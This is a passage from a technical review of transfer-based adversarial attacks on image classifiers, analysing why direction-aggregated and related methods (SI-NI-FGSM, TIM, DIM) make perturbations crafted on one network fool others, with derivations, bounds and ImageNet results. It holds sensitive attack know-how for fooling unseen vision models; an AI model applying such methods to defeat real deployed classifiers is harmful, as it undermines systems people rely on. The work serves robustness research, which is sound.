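| 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

A vote over 31 copies is fairly reliable for a pixel where the copies modestly favour one direction, but it helps little where they split almost evenly. Mistakes can also cluster, because the same 31 copies vote on neighbouring pixels.

### When the vote and the average disagree

Without the symmetry assumption, the vote can oppose the mean, as it did with the five copies in the earlier example, and extra votes then make that outcome more certain. Bernstein and colleagues describe a gradient that equals 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, but a majority vote over 31 samples would almost always be negative.

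They checked the assumption on three randomly chosen weights of a ResNet-18 during training and found that the gradient distributions were close to symmetric, with one peak. But each gradient was an average over 128 images, and averages tend towards a symmetric bell curve. In the direction-aggregated attack, each vote comes from a single noisy copy, so this reason for expecting symmetry does not apply.

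The rippled loss shows how much that can matter. Its slopes cluster near −3 and 5, so their distribution has two peaks. Where the ripple falls most steeply, the smoothed slope at $\sigma = 0.1$ is 0.46, but a noisy copy has a positive slope with a probability of only 0.497, so no number of votes will reliably find the right direction. If the noise were symmetric with one peak, the bound on wrong signs would guarantee a probability of at least 0.54. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 raises the probability of a positive slope to 0.58. In this example, direction aggregation needs more noise than gradient averaging to get past the same ripple.

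Even under symmetric noise, voting can require more copies than averaging. If the noise is Gaussian and the signal weak, a vote needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many copies to be equally reliable, so voting over 30 copies is about as reliable as averaging 19. Heavier tails reverse the ranking. Under Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the average needs twice as many copies as the vote.

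The case for the inner sign therefore depends on how a pixel's gradient is distributed across noisy copies. Huang and colleagues do not report this distribution.

### The smoothed-classifier argument

They do offer a theoretical argument of their own, which builds on the link to a smoothed classifier, the one whose output is an average over noisy copies. Since their attack without the inner sign would be an attack on that classifier, they conclude that the method can reduce overfitting to the surrogate. (Researchers also use smoothed classifiers as a defence, for other reasons.)

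But the attack averages gradients of the loss, and averaging the loss is different from averaging the classifier's output. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the surrogate gives the true label on copy $i$, so that the loss there is $L_i = -\log p_i$. The smoothed loss has the gradient $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla L_i$. For the smoothed classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability, and its gradient is

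$$-\nabla \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \nabla L_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This gives each copy a weight proportional to $p_i$, on top of the factor of about $1 - p_i$ that the gradient $\nabla L_i$ already contains. If the score gradients are of similar size, the copies count as follows, up to a common factor for each rule:

| Probability of the true label on the copy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
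|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when attacking the smoothed loss | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Weight when attacking the smoothed classifier | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Weight when summing signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the gradients without first taking the sign of each one produces an attack on the smoothed loss. This attack gives the most weight to noisy copies that already fool the surrogate, while an attack on the smoothed classifier gives them almost none.

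With the inner sign in place, the average may not be the gradient of any smoothed function. Consider an image with two pixel values, $u$ and $v$, and the loss $L = uv$. The gradient is $(v, u)$, so the average votes are $2\Phi(v/\sigma) - 1$ for the first pixel and $2\Phi(u/\sigma) - 1$ for the second, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If these were the partial derivatives of a single function, the first would change with $v$ at the same rate as the second changes with $u$. The two rates are equal only where $u$ and $v$ have the same magnitude. The vote totals, which momentum accumulates, are therefore not the gradient of any loss.

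A single step without momentum uses only the sign of each pixel's total, so with enough noisy copies, direction aggregation matches gradient averaging at every pixel where the mean and median gradients have the same sign. The argument carries over at those pixels but does not cover the others. Even for gradient averaging, it depends on the assumption that examples built on a smoothed classifier overfit less, which Huang and colleagues call reasonable but do not prove.

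### Theorems about transfer

A guarantee about transfer has to involve the target. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that don't share adversarial examples, proves bounds on the probability that an example fools both of two models. They depend on the cosine similarity of the models' loss gradients and on smoothness, the largest rate $\beta$ at which either gradient changes. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, the lower bound has the form

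$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \ge a - k\sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine similarity over all inputs and labels. The terms $a$ and $k$ combine the models' error rates, the success rate on the surrogate, the budget and $\beta$. Attacks that accept any wrong label have a bound of similar form. More similar gradients raise the guaranteed transfer, and less smooth models lower it.

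Its conditions are demanding. A single image where the two gradients are perpendicular brings $S_{\min}$ down to 0. If the correction term in $k$ is small, as *TRS* argues, $k$ is close to 1 for an attack that nearly always fools the surrogate. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, the bound is then positive only if $S_{\min}$ is above roughly 0.5, which means the gradients must be less than about 60 degrees apart at every image.

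Both models must also have a finite $\beta$. Strictly speaking, networks built from ReLU units, such as Inception and ResNet, have no finite $\beta$, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. By the bound above, Gaussian smoothing would give the surrogate a finite $\beta$, but the attacker can't smooth the target. The budget in the theorem is a Euclidean length, and the error terms grow as $\beta$ times its square. For a perturbation of length 8,300, those terms will dominate unless the loss is almost linear. The matching upper bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep its denominator positive.

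Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, replaced the global $\beta$ with the largest curvature of the loss at the data points, which researchers can estimate. They used the revised bound to study why surrogates adversarially trained on small perturbations produce examples that transfer better than those from ordinary surrogates, while training on large perturbations makes transfer worse. They argue that adversarial training makes the loss smoother but also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. As training perturbations grow, the lost similarity eventually outweighs the added smoothness. Choosing $\sigma$ may involve the same tradeoff, since strong noise also smooths the loss but risks removing what the models share.

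Another group of results concerns flatness, the property that the loss stays high throughout a neighbourhood of the adversarial example. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) proposes an attack that seeks flat regions, and lists the lack of a theoretical link between flatness and transfer as a limitation. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derived one:

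$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{surrogate}} + \text{sharpness} + \frac{D}{c_1} + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K.$$

Here $R_{\text{target}}$ is the expected failure of the example on target models drawn from some population, and $R_{\text{surrogate}}$ is its average failure on $K$ surrogates. Sharpness is how much that failure can increase within a small radius of the example. $D$ measures how differently the surrogate and target populations respond to adversarial examples, $r$ is an upper bound on the failure over the surrogate population, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The last term, $\varepsilon_K$, accounts for sampling only $K$ surrogates and holds with a chosen level of confidence.

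The formula for $\varepsilon_K$ divides by $\sqrt{K-1}$, so the bound is infinite with one surrogate. If 30 noisy copies counted as 30 different surrogates, $\varepsilon_K$ would still be about 40 for a 299 by 299 image with the radius equal to the pixel budget, while failure is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting $\varepsilon_K$ below 1 would take roughly 47,000 surrogates. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting success rates.

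It is also compatible with *Transferability Bound Theory*, which derives a different bound and uses it to challenge the belief that flatter examples transfer better. Reducing sharpness helps only if the other terms don't grow as a result. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) borrows ideas from domain generalisation, the study of how models handle unfamiliar kinds of data, but says that concrete evidence connecting that field to adversarial transfer is still lacking.

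### Errors that noise leaves in place

Noise drawn around one image cannot reduce $D$. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at a noisy copy has three parts:

$$\nabla_x L(x + \xi, y) = s + b + r(\xi),$$

where $s$ is shared with the target, $b$ is an error that the surrogate makes throughout the neighbourhood, and $r(\xi)$ is local fluctuation that averages to zero. Gradient averaging converges to $s + b$ as the number of copies grows. If the fluctuation is symmetric, the majority vote converges to the sign of $s + b$. Neither method removes $b$.

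For instance, the surrogate may recognise a bird largely by the branch behind it, while the target relies on the beak. Every noisy copy still contains the branch, so all 30 gradients will tend to point towards altering it. In the one-dimensional example, if the target's loss fell steadily as $x$ increased, smoothing the surrogate would make every step wrong, whereas without smoothing 42% of points would give the right direction by accident.

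Wu and colleagues assume that such errors are small, reasoning that two networks with high test accuracy must have broadly similar loss surfaces and differ mainly in local detail. But in their own experiments with I-FGSM, 58.7% of examples built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13, while only 15.9% of those built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. As they point out, similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

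## Measurements of gradients and loss surfaces

Researchers with copies of both the surrogate and the target can compute the target's gradient, which a transfer attacker cannot. Several groups have used such access to test whether averaging steers an attack towards something the two networks share. Others have compared finished perturbations or mapped the loss around them.

### Alignment with the target's gradient

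Suppose an attack moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ along a pattern of signs $s$. To first order, the target's loss changes by

$$L_B(x + \epsilon s) - L_B(x) \approx \epsilon\, s^\top g_B = \epsilon \sqrt{n}\, \|g_B\|_2 \cos(s, g_B),$$

where $g_B$ is the target's gradient and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even small cosines matter in so many dimensions. A random sign pattern on a 299 by 299 image typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the target's gradient, in either direction, so a perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 changes the loss about 25 times as much.

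Wu and colleagues measured the cosine between the surrogate's gradient, averaged over noisy copies of an image, and the target's gradient. They tested two pairs of networks, one from the same family (VGG-13 as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the target) and one from different families (DenseNet-121 and VGG-13). With noise of 15 grey levels, the average cosine over 5,000 images rose steadily with the number of noisy copies and was higher than the cosine for the surrogate's ordinary gradient at the clean image.

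The steady rise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let the gradient at each copy be a constant part $c$ plus an independent fluctuation, perpendicular to both $c$ and $g_B$, whose mean squared length is $\rho$ times that of $c$. Then the average $G_m$ of $m$ gradients satisfies

$$\cos(G_m, g_B) \approx \frac{\cos(c, g_B)}{\sqrt{1 + \rho/m}}.$$

With $\rho = 10$, one copy gives 30% of the limiting cosine, 20 copies give 82% and 100 copies give 95%. The curve would have this shape for any target whose gradient is at all aligned with $c$. The comparison with the clean image is stronger evidence, because the arithmetic does not guarantee that averaging gradients at noisy copies will give a better direction than the gradient at the clean image.

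These cosines are for raw averages, whereas the attack moves along their signs. Huang and colleagues do not report the cosine for summed signs, so the measurement supports averaging over noise in general but does not show whether taking each gradient's sign before summing helps.

Wu and colleagues also split one gradient into two parts and tried each on both networks. They took a photograph of a table lamp and averaged the gradients of ResNet-34 over 1,000 noisy copies to get a direction $G$. The rest of the ordinary gradient $g$ is

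$$h = g - (g^\top \hat{G})\,\hat{G},$$

where $\hat{G}$ is $G$ scaled to length 1. They then moved the image across the plane spanned by $G$ and $h$ and recorded how each network labelled it. A small movement along either direction fooled ResNet-34. On DenseNet-121, a small movement along $G$ was enough, but even a large one along $h$ didn't change the label.

One would expect this if $h$ contained the surrogate's quirks. It also tests this more directly than the cosine does, since they applied each part of the gradient separately and looked at the outcome. But it involves only one photograph, of a lamp, and one pair of networks. Measuring the distance to the target's decision boundary along $G$ and $h$ for all 5,000 images would show how typical that photograph is.

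Both measurements start from the clean image, while an iterative attack soon moves away from it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, compared the attack's direction with the target's gradient at every iteration, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target. Their attack takes ten small trial steps, averages the gradients along the way, then returns to its starting point and takes one full step. It had a higher average cosine similarity than I-FGSM and the momentum attacks, and it fooled VGG-16 on 90.0% of images, against 42.1% for I-FGSM. The trial steps involve no random noise, so averaging gradients along a short path can evidently improve alignment without it.

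### Similarity between perturbations

Huang and colleagues attacked the same images on four surrogates (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101) and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting perturbations. If direction aggregation removes what is specific to each surrogate, the perturbations should become more similar.

If two perturbations both move every pixel value by the full budget and agree in sign on a fraction $a$ of the values, their cosine is $2a - 1$. A cosine of 0.1 therefore means that they agree on 55% of the values.

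The iterative versions of the direction-aggregated attack generally produced perturbations that were more similar across surrogates than those from the other attacks. The one-step version, DA-FGSM, produced perturbations that were hardly more similar than FGSM's, yet they transferred much better. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DA-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 47.0% of images, compared with 26.7% for FGSM. The improvement in transfer therefore doesn't require greater similarity between perturbations.

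Aggregation reduced underfitting to the surrogate, Inception-v3, raising the success rate on that model from 67.1% to 87.6%, but it barely changed the similarity between perturbations. This counts against Huang and colleagues' suggestion that one-step perturbations are limited in how similar they can be because they underfit the surrogate. A better explanation may be that the cosine between perturbations weights every pixel value equally, while the target's loss depends much more on some pixel values than on others. A few more correct signs where the target's gradient is large could greatly improve transfer without raising the cosine much.

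High similarity isn't sufficient for transfer either. An attack that brightened every pixel value by 16 would produce the same perturbation on every surrogate, with a cosine similarity of 1, but would rarely fool a model. Three of the four surrogates also belong to the Inception family, so some of the similarity may reflect features that other targets lack.

### Transfer depends on the direction

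Similarity also leaves open why transfer between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 works so much better one way than the other. The attack success rates that Wu and colleagues measured for these and other networks, with a budget of 15, help to narrow down the cause:

| Surrogate | Target | One step (FGSM), % | Five steps (I-FGSM), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
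| ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | 33.2 | 46.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | 38.5 | 73.6 |
| VGG-13 | VGG-16 | 58.8 | 90.7 |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

Their text compares 58.7% with 19.1%, but the 19.1% comes from the one-step attack.

Asymmetric transfer doesn't rule out a role for similar boundaries. Two networks can have similar gradients while one is easier to fool because its boundary lies closer to most images. That explanation is unlikely here, because five-step examples built on ResNet-101 fooled DenseNet-121 slightly more often than they fooled VGG-13, so DenseNet-121 isn't an especially hard target. More plausibly, VGG-13 is a poor surrogate for networks outside its own family.

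If VGG-13 were a poor surrogate because its gradients are unusually noisy, averaging should narrow the gap between the two directions of transfer. With 100 gradients per image, averaging raised the success rate of attacks built on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-13 from 62.2% to 82.2%. In the reverse direction, the rate rose from 24.1% to 49.2%. The odds of success roughly tripled both ways, and most of the asymmetry remained. This suggests a difference between the networks that averaging over noise around one image doesn't remove.

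Model size may explain part of that difference. VGG-13 has more than ten times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, and Wu and colleagues found that surrogates with many parameters or low test accuracy produced examples that transferred less well to VGG-19. However, they did not include VGG networks among the surrogates in that comparison, and they could not explain the effect of size.

### When more steps help

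The same experiments only partly support the idea that stronger attacks overfit. I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in 22 of the 30 surrogate-target pairs. Its advantage was largest when both models came from the same family, as in attacks from VGG-13 on VGG-16. All eight exceptions had a VGG surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet target.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on how similar the networks are. This is compatible with overfitting if an attack can fit features that the source network shares with a related target. Fitting VGG-13 closely helps an attack against VGG-16 but hurts it against ResNet-18.

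The step size Wu and colleagues used probably also helped I-FGSM. Their steps add up to more than the budget, whereas the steps add up to exactly the budget in most of the experiments where I-FGSM lost to FGSM on Inception networks. If the sign at a pixel were a coin toss at every step, five steps of 5 would leave the pixel an average of 8.4 grey levels from its original value, or 56% of their budget. Ten steps of 1.6 would leave it an average of 3.9 grey levels away, or 25% of a budget of 16. Their multi-step perturbations were therefore probably closer in size to those of FGSM, which makes the comparison fairer. The experiments also used different networks, so the effect of step size alone remains uncertain.

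### Curved boundaries, noisy gradients and unsteady updates

Huang and colleagues support their explanation, that the surrogate's boundary is strongly curved, with a schematic drawing and did not measure curvature. In the drawing, the ordinary attack direction is the best one for the surrogate. They also suspect that aggregation helps more on surrogates with more curved boundaries. Measuring the curvature of each surrogate's boundary would be a useful test of this.

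An experiment by Wu and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fits this account. One-step examples built on a network with no hidden layers, whose decision boundaries are flat, had success rates of 63% to 64% on deeper networks. Examples built on a network with eight hidden layers had success rates of only 29% to 31% on the other networks. But the networks also differ in depth and number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

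DA-FGSM's success on its own surrogate, Inception-v3, conflicts with the drawing. If the ordinary attack direction were the best one for attacking that model, replacing it with the aggregated direction should have lowered the success rate, but the rate rose by about 20 points. The gradient gives the best direction only for a very small step. Over 16 grey levels, a direction averaged over nearby points can work better on both the surrogate and the target, so some of the improvement in transfer may come from a better step and have little to do with overfitting.

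Wu and colleagues blame noisy gradients instead. Their cosine measurements support this, but a curved boundary would produce similar results, since gradients at neighbouring points differ in both cases. Comparing gradients at a range of distances from the image would help to separate the two explanations, because the gradient turns gradually along a smoothly curved boundary, while a noisy gradient varies erratically even between very close points. Neither group made this comparison.

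Another possible explanation is that averaging keeps successive updates from cancelling. Yang and colleagues found that attacks without averaging transfer less well when they take smaller steps. With ten times as many iterations, MI-FGSM's average success rate on other networks fell from 70.5% to 65.0% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 39.9% to 27.1% with Inception-v3. They argue that small steps make the attack oscillate and get stuck at a poor local maximum. But overfitting would cause the same decline, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

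Niu tested steadiness more directly by changing how an attack chooses its sample points within an iteration. One version drew them at random around the current image. Another placed each new point in the direction of the accumulated gradients from earlier points, which made the later gradients agree more closely with the final average. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this steadier version had an average success rate of 58.8% on eight other models, compared with 63.7% for random sampling. The two versions had almost the same success rate on ResNet-50 itself.

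More agreement between gradients is therefore not always better. Gradients from samples that all lie on one side of the image can agree because the samples cover less of the neighbourhood. The experiment changed where the samples lay as well as how much their gradients agreed. It did not directly vary how steady successive updates were, so steadier updates could still help when the samples remain diverse.

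### Flat regions of high loss

The remaining explanation is that transfer depends on where the finished example lies on the surrogate's loss surface. If the surrogate's loss is high everywhere near the example, a target with a slightly different loss surface will probably also have a high loss there. If the example lies on a narrow peak, a small difference between the surfaces may be enough to make the target's loss low.

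For an adversarial example to transfer, the loss around it has to be high as well as flat. A photograph that the surrogate labels correctly with 99.9% confidence usually lies in a very flat region, because the gradient contains a factor of $1 - p_y$, which is 0.001 here, but the photograph is not an adversarial example.

The most direct evidence that flatness is linked to transfer comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, which measured how much the loss on two surrogates varies around adversarial examples and compared this with how well the examples transferred. Flatter examples transferred better, and the rank correlation was very strong (ordering the results by flatness gave nearly the same order as ordering them by transfer). The standard deviation of the loss predicted transfer better than its slope did. All the examples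 fooled their surrogates, so the correlation isn't just due to attacks that failed on the surrogate.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether adversarial images still fool a target model after being altered. They built the images on DenseNet-121, then rotated, blurred or compressed them, or added noise, and counted how many of the altered images ResNet-34 labelled correctly again. Images from the variance-reduced attack withstood these changes much better than ordinary adversarial images, although the attack had averaged only over Gaussian noise.

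Researchers then built attacks that explicitly optimise for flatness of the loss surface. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which penalises large gradients around the adversarial example, and reported better transfer.

Niu plotted the average loss around 32 adversarial examples and found that PGN produced a flatter surface than plain random sampling, but with a lower peak. The drawback of a lower peak is clearest in targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. On the surrogate ResNet-50 itself, PGN succeeded on 49.5% of images and MI-FGSM on 98.1%. When any wrong label counted, PGN still transferred far better than MI-FGSM, so the flatter surface was worth the lower peak for that purpose.

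*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* raises another objection, that an attack can settle on a small flat spot surrounded by steep changes in the loss. The paper distinguishes two measures of flatness around an example $x^*$, where lower values mean a flatter region. With $\ell = -L$ and a neighbourhood $B$ of radius $\xi$, they are

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x' \in B}\left[\ell(x') - \ell(x^*)\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \max_{x' \in B}\|\nabla \ell(x')\|_2.$$

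$\Psi_0$ is the largest drop in the surrogate's loss within the neighbourhood, and $\Psi_1$ is based on the steepest slope there. The paper argues that attacks that target the slope, such as PGN, can end at a small flat spot rather than on a broad plateau, and it proposes combining the two measures.

If $B$ is a Euclidean ball, the loss can't fall by more than the steepest slope times the radius, so $\Psi_0 \le \Psi_1$. An example with a truly low $\Psi_1$ therefore can't have a large drop in loss within that radius. The problem arises when the steep part lies outside the radius, or when the attack estimates the maximum from a few samples and misses it. Both are plausible in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but the paper's direct evidence is a sketch and loss plots for a handful of images.

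Such plots are also limited because they show the loss along only one or two random directions. The expected curvature along a random direction is the average over all $n$ dimensions, so a sharp bend in a single direction contributes only $1/n$ of its curvature, or about one part in 268,000 for a 299 by 299 image. Multi-step perturbations tend towards the sharpest directions, which a random slice nearly always misses, so a surface can look flat in the plot and still be steep in the directions that matter for transfer.

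### Correlation and cause

Flat adversarial examples transferred better than sharp ones, and averaging did not turn the surrogate's gradient away from the target's. Without these results, the explanations based on flatness and gradient alignment would be doubtful, but the correlations don't establish that either property causes the improvement in transfer.

Averaging is an obvious common cause of flatness and transfer. An attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input maximises the average loss in a neighbourhood, so it tends to find flatter regions by design. The same averaging may improve transfer by cancelling noise specific to the surrogate model. Flatness and transfer would then rise together across attacks even if flatness had no effect on transfer. The correlation reported for flatness is especially open to this problem because the study averaged its results over examples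 and targets, which apparently leaves differences between attacks as the main source of variation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that flatter examples from a single attack transfer better.

By the first-order formula, a higher cosine with the target's gradient means a larger increase in the target's loss for a given perturbation size and gradient length, so the cosine is close to being a measure of transfer itself. It can show that averaging finds a better direction, but not whether noise, curvature or something else made the surrogate's original direction worse. Similarly, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that adversarial examples more often fool the targets on which their loss is higher, which is almost true by definition.

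Experiments that change one property at a time can separate these explanations. To test flatness, researchers could build pairs of adversarial examples from the same image with equal surrogate loss, perturbation size and gradient count, differing only in how quickly the loss falls nearby. If the flatter example in each pair still transferred better, averaging gradients could not fully explain the correlation by causing both flatness and transfer.

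## The original transfer experiments on ImageNet

The main evidence for the direction-aggregated attack comes from experiments in which Huang and colleagues ran complete attacks on a surrogate and counted how often the resulting images fooled other networks. They described the attack as the new state of the art. In 2021, that meant beating SI-NI-FGSM and its combinations with DIM and TIM, which Lin and colleagues had published in 2019.

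### Images, networks and settings

Huang and colleagues reused the 1,000 ImageNet validation images that Lin and colleagues had selected, and they say that all the tested networks label these images correctly. Lin and colleagues say only that the images are "almost correctly classified", so the networks may mislabel a few even before any attack.

An image that a target already mislabels counts as a success for every attack. The adversarially trained targets can't mislabel many of the images, because the weakest attack on each of them succeeded on only 2.7% to 4.7%. Mislabeled images also raise all the success rates on a target by about the same amount, so they hardly affect comparisons between attacks.

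The experiments used four normally trained networks as surrogates, one at a time: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101. Each surrogate had six targets, the other three networks plus three trained with ensemble adversarial training (training on adversarial examples precomputed from other, fixed models). Two of the adversarially trained networks are versions of Inception-v3, labelled ens3 and ens4, and the third is an Inception-ResNet-v2. The direction-aggregated attacks used their default settings.

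### Results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate

DA-MI-FGSM had a higher success rate than SI-NI-FGSM on all six targets. On the normally trained targets, its success rate was 4.6 to 5.2 points higher. For example, it fooled Inception-v4 on 80.6% of images, compared with 76.0% for SI-NI-FGSM. On the adversarially trained targets, its success rate was 9.0 to 10.4 points higher, although both attacks failed on most images.

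Each attack improved when combined with TIM, DIM or both. The table gives averages over the three targets of each kind. "Momentum only" means MI-FGSM in the first row and the ordinary TIM, DIM and TI-DIM attacks in the rows below.

| Added component | Normal targets: momentum only | SI-NI | DA | Adversarially trained targets: momentum only | SI-NI | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 10.7 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
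| TIM | 43.4 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 43.7 | 61.1 |
| DIM | 61.5 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 16.2 | 30.6 | 50.8 |
| TI-DIM | 61.7 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 72.4 |

The largest improvements were on the adversarially trained targets, where DA-TI-DIM averaged 72.4%, against 53.0% for SI-NI-TI-DIM, the best baseline. On the normally trained targets, its lead was only 3.9 points. TIM's smoothing made almost no difference to the aggregated attack on normally trained targets (77.1% without it, 76.9% with it) but added 25 points on the adversarially trained ones.

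The larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 images per attack, the difference between two success rates near 35% has a standard error of about 2.1 points if the runs are independent. A lead of 10.4 points is almost five standard errors, and the 4.6-point lead on Inception-v4 is about 2.5.

The same experiments include versions without momentum, which complicate the overfitting explanation. On Inception-v4, I-FGSM succeeded on 20.7% of images. Aggregation alone raised this to 44.0%, momentum alone to 40.0%, and the two together to 80.6%. Aggregation multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 3.0 and momentum by 2.6. Together they multiplied the odds by 16, compared with the 7.7 expected if their effects had simply multiplied. Each seems to make the other more effective, which is a stronger relationship than the claim that they are "orthogonal" implies.

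Aggregation alone did not always stop extra steps from reducing transfer. DA-I-FGSM did worse than the single-step DA-FGSM on all three normally trained targets, by 3.0 to 7.7 points, just as I-FGSM did worse than FGSM. On the adversarially trained targets, I-FGSM was still worse than FGSM, but DA-I-FGSM beat DA-FGSM by 2.9 to 5.4 points. The losses on normally trained targets suggest that aggregation does not prevent overfitting to the surrogate in general.

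### The exception: Inception-ResNet-v2

Huang and colleagues compared the TIM, DIM and TI-DIM combinations on all four surrogates, which gives 72 comparisons with the matching SI-NI attack. Direction aggregation won 63 of them. It lost the other nine, all with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate and a normally trained target, by between 0.6 and 6.4 points. The results for TI-DIM show the pattern:

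| Surrogate | Success on the surrogate: SI-NI | DA | Other normal networks: SI-NI | DA | Adversarially trained targets: SI-NI | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 53.0 | 72.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.1 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 68.5 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 65.3 | 80.3 |

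Huang and colleagues suggest that their attack underfits Inception-ResNet-v2, since it fooled that network itself on only about 95% of images, while the SI-NI attacks fooled it on more than 99%. They propose running more iterations, because in their tests success on normally trained targets rose with the number of iterations.

With TI-DIM, the aggregated attack was 4.6 points behind on the surrogate and 4.8 points behind on the three normally trained targets. If the images that failed on the surrogate also failed on the targets, they could account for most of the shortfall on the targets. But the two shortfalls differed with DIM, where the attack was 4.1 points behind on the surrogate and only 1.7 points behind on the targets.

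Aggregation is also unlikely to have caused the underfitting. Ordinary DIM fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 93.6% of images and ordinary TI-DIM on 92.4%. Adding aggregation raised these rates slightly, to 95.0% and 94.5%, while adding the SI-NI components raised both to 99.1%. This surrogate is apparently hard to fool reliably with randomly resized images, and SI-NI helps with that more than aggregation does. Aggregation lowered success on the surrogate only for TIM, from 97.5% to 94.0%.

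On the adversarially trained targets, the images that supposedly underfit the surrogate still outperformed the SI-NI images in all nine comparisons, by 2.1 to 19.0 points. So whether a looser fit helps depends on the target. Wu and colleagues had found something similar with VGG surrogates, where a close fit helped against related networks and hurt against others. Two of the three normally trained targets here are Inception networks, so they are closely related to the surrogate.

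Researchers can explain almost any result with labels such as "overfit" and "underfit" if they choose the label after seeing the result. One could test this explanation by continuing the attack on Inception-ResNet-v2 until it fools the surrogate on 99% of images, then checking whether the deficit on normally trained targets disappears.

### Four surrogates at once

In the other main experiment, Huang and colleagues attacked all four normally trained networks together. They averaged the networks' raw class scores with equal weights and computed the gradient of the resulting loss. This left only the three adversarially trained networks as targets.

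DA-TI-DIM averaged 94.6% on these, the figure in the paper's abstract, and SI-NI-TI-DIM averaged 93.5%. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, the gap between the two attacks had been more than 19 points.

Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because two success rates above 90% must be within 10 percentage points of each other. But the gap also shrinks on the odds scale, which accounts for this limit. The odds of success for DA-TI-DIM were 2.3 times those for SI-NI-TI-DIM with Inception-v3 alone, and 1.2 times with four surrogates. This fits the analogy with training data, since attacking more networks leaves less overfitting for aggregation to remove. Aggregation still helped more in the weaker combinations, where DA-DIM averaged 88.9% and SI-NI-DIM 81.0%.

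### How certain is a lead of one point?

If an attack truly succeeds on 94% of such images, the standard error of its measured rate on one target is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1000}} \approx 0.0075,$$

or 0.75 points. For a difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of images, it is about 1.06 points. The leads on the individual targets were as follows:

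| Target | SI-NI-TI-DIM, % | DA-TI-DIM, % | Extra images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | 96.0 | 96.2 | 2 |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | 94.3 | 94.7 | 4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (adversarially trained) | 90.3 | 93.0 | 27 |

The average lead of 1.1 points thus comes almost entirely from one network.

Both attacks used the same 1,000 images, so treating the runs as independent probably exaggerates the error. Some photographs are easy for every attack and others hard for every attack, and neither kind helps to separate the two methods. The informative images are those on which only one attack succeeded. Let $b$ be the number on which only DA-TI-DIM succeeded and $c$ the number on which only SI-NI-TI-DIM did. If the attacks were equally good, each of these images would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the lead in standard errors would be

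$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

Huang and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$, but the success rates limit them. On the ens3 network, $b - c$ is 2. The most favourable case is $b = 2$ and $c = 0$, but two fair coins land alike half the time. On ens4, the most favourable case is $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, and four fair coins all land alike one time in eight, so neither lead is distinguishable from chance.

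On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, DA-TI-DIM failed on 70 images and SI-NI-TI-DIM on 97. The value of $z$ is 5.2 if every image in the first group was also in the second ($b = 27$, $c = 0$), and 2.1 if the groups had no image in common ($b = 97$, $c = 70$). The actual value must lie between these, so DA-TI-DIM's advantage on this network is probably not just due to chance in which images were chosen.

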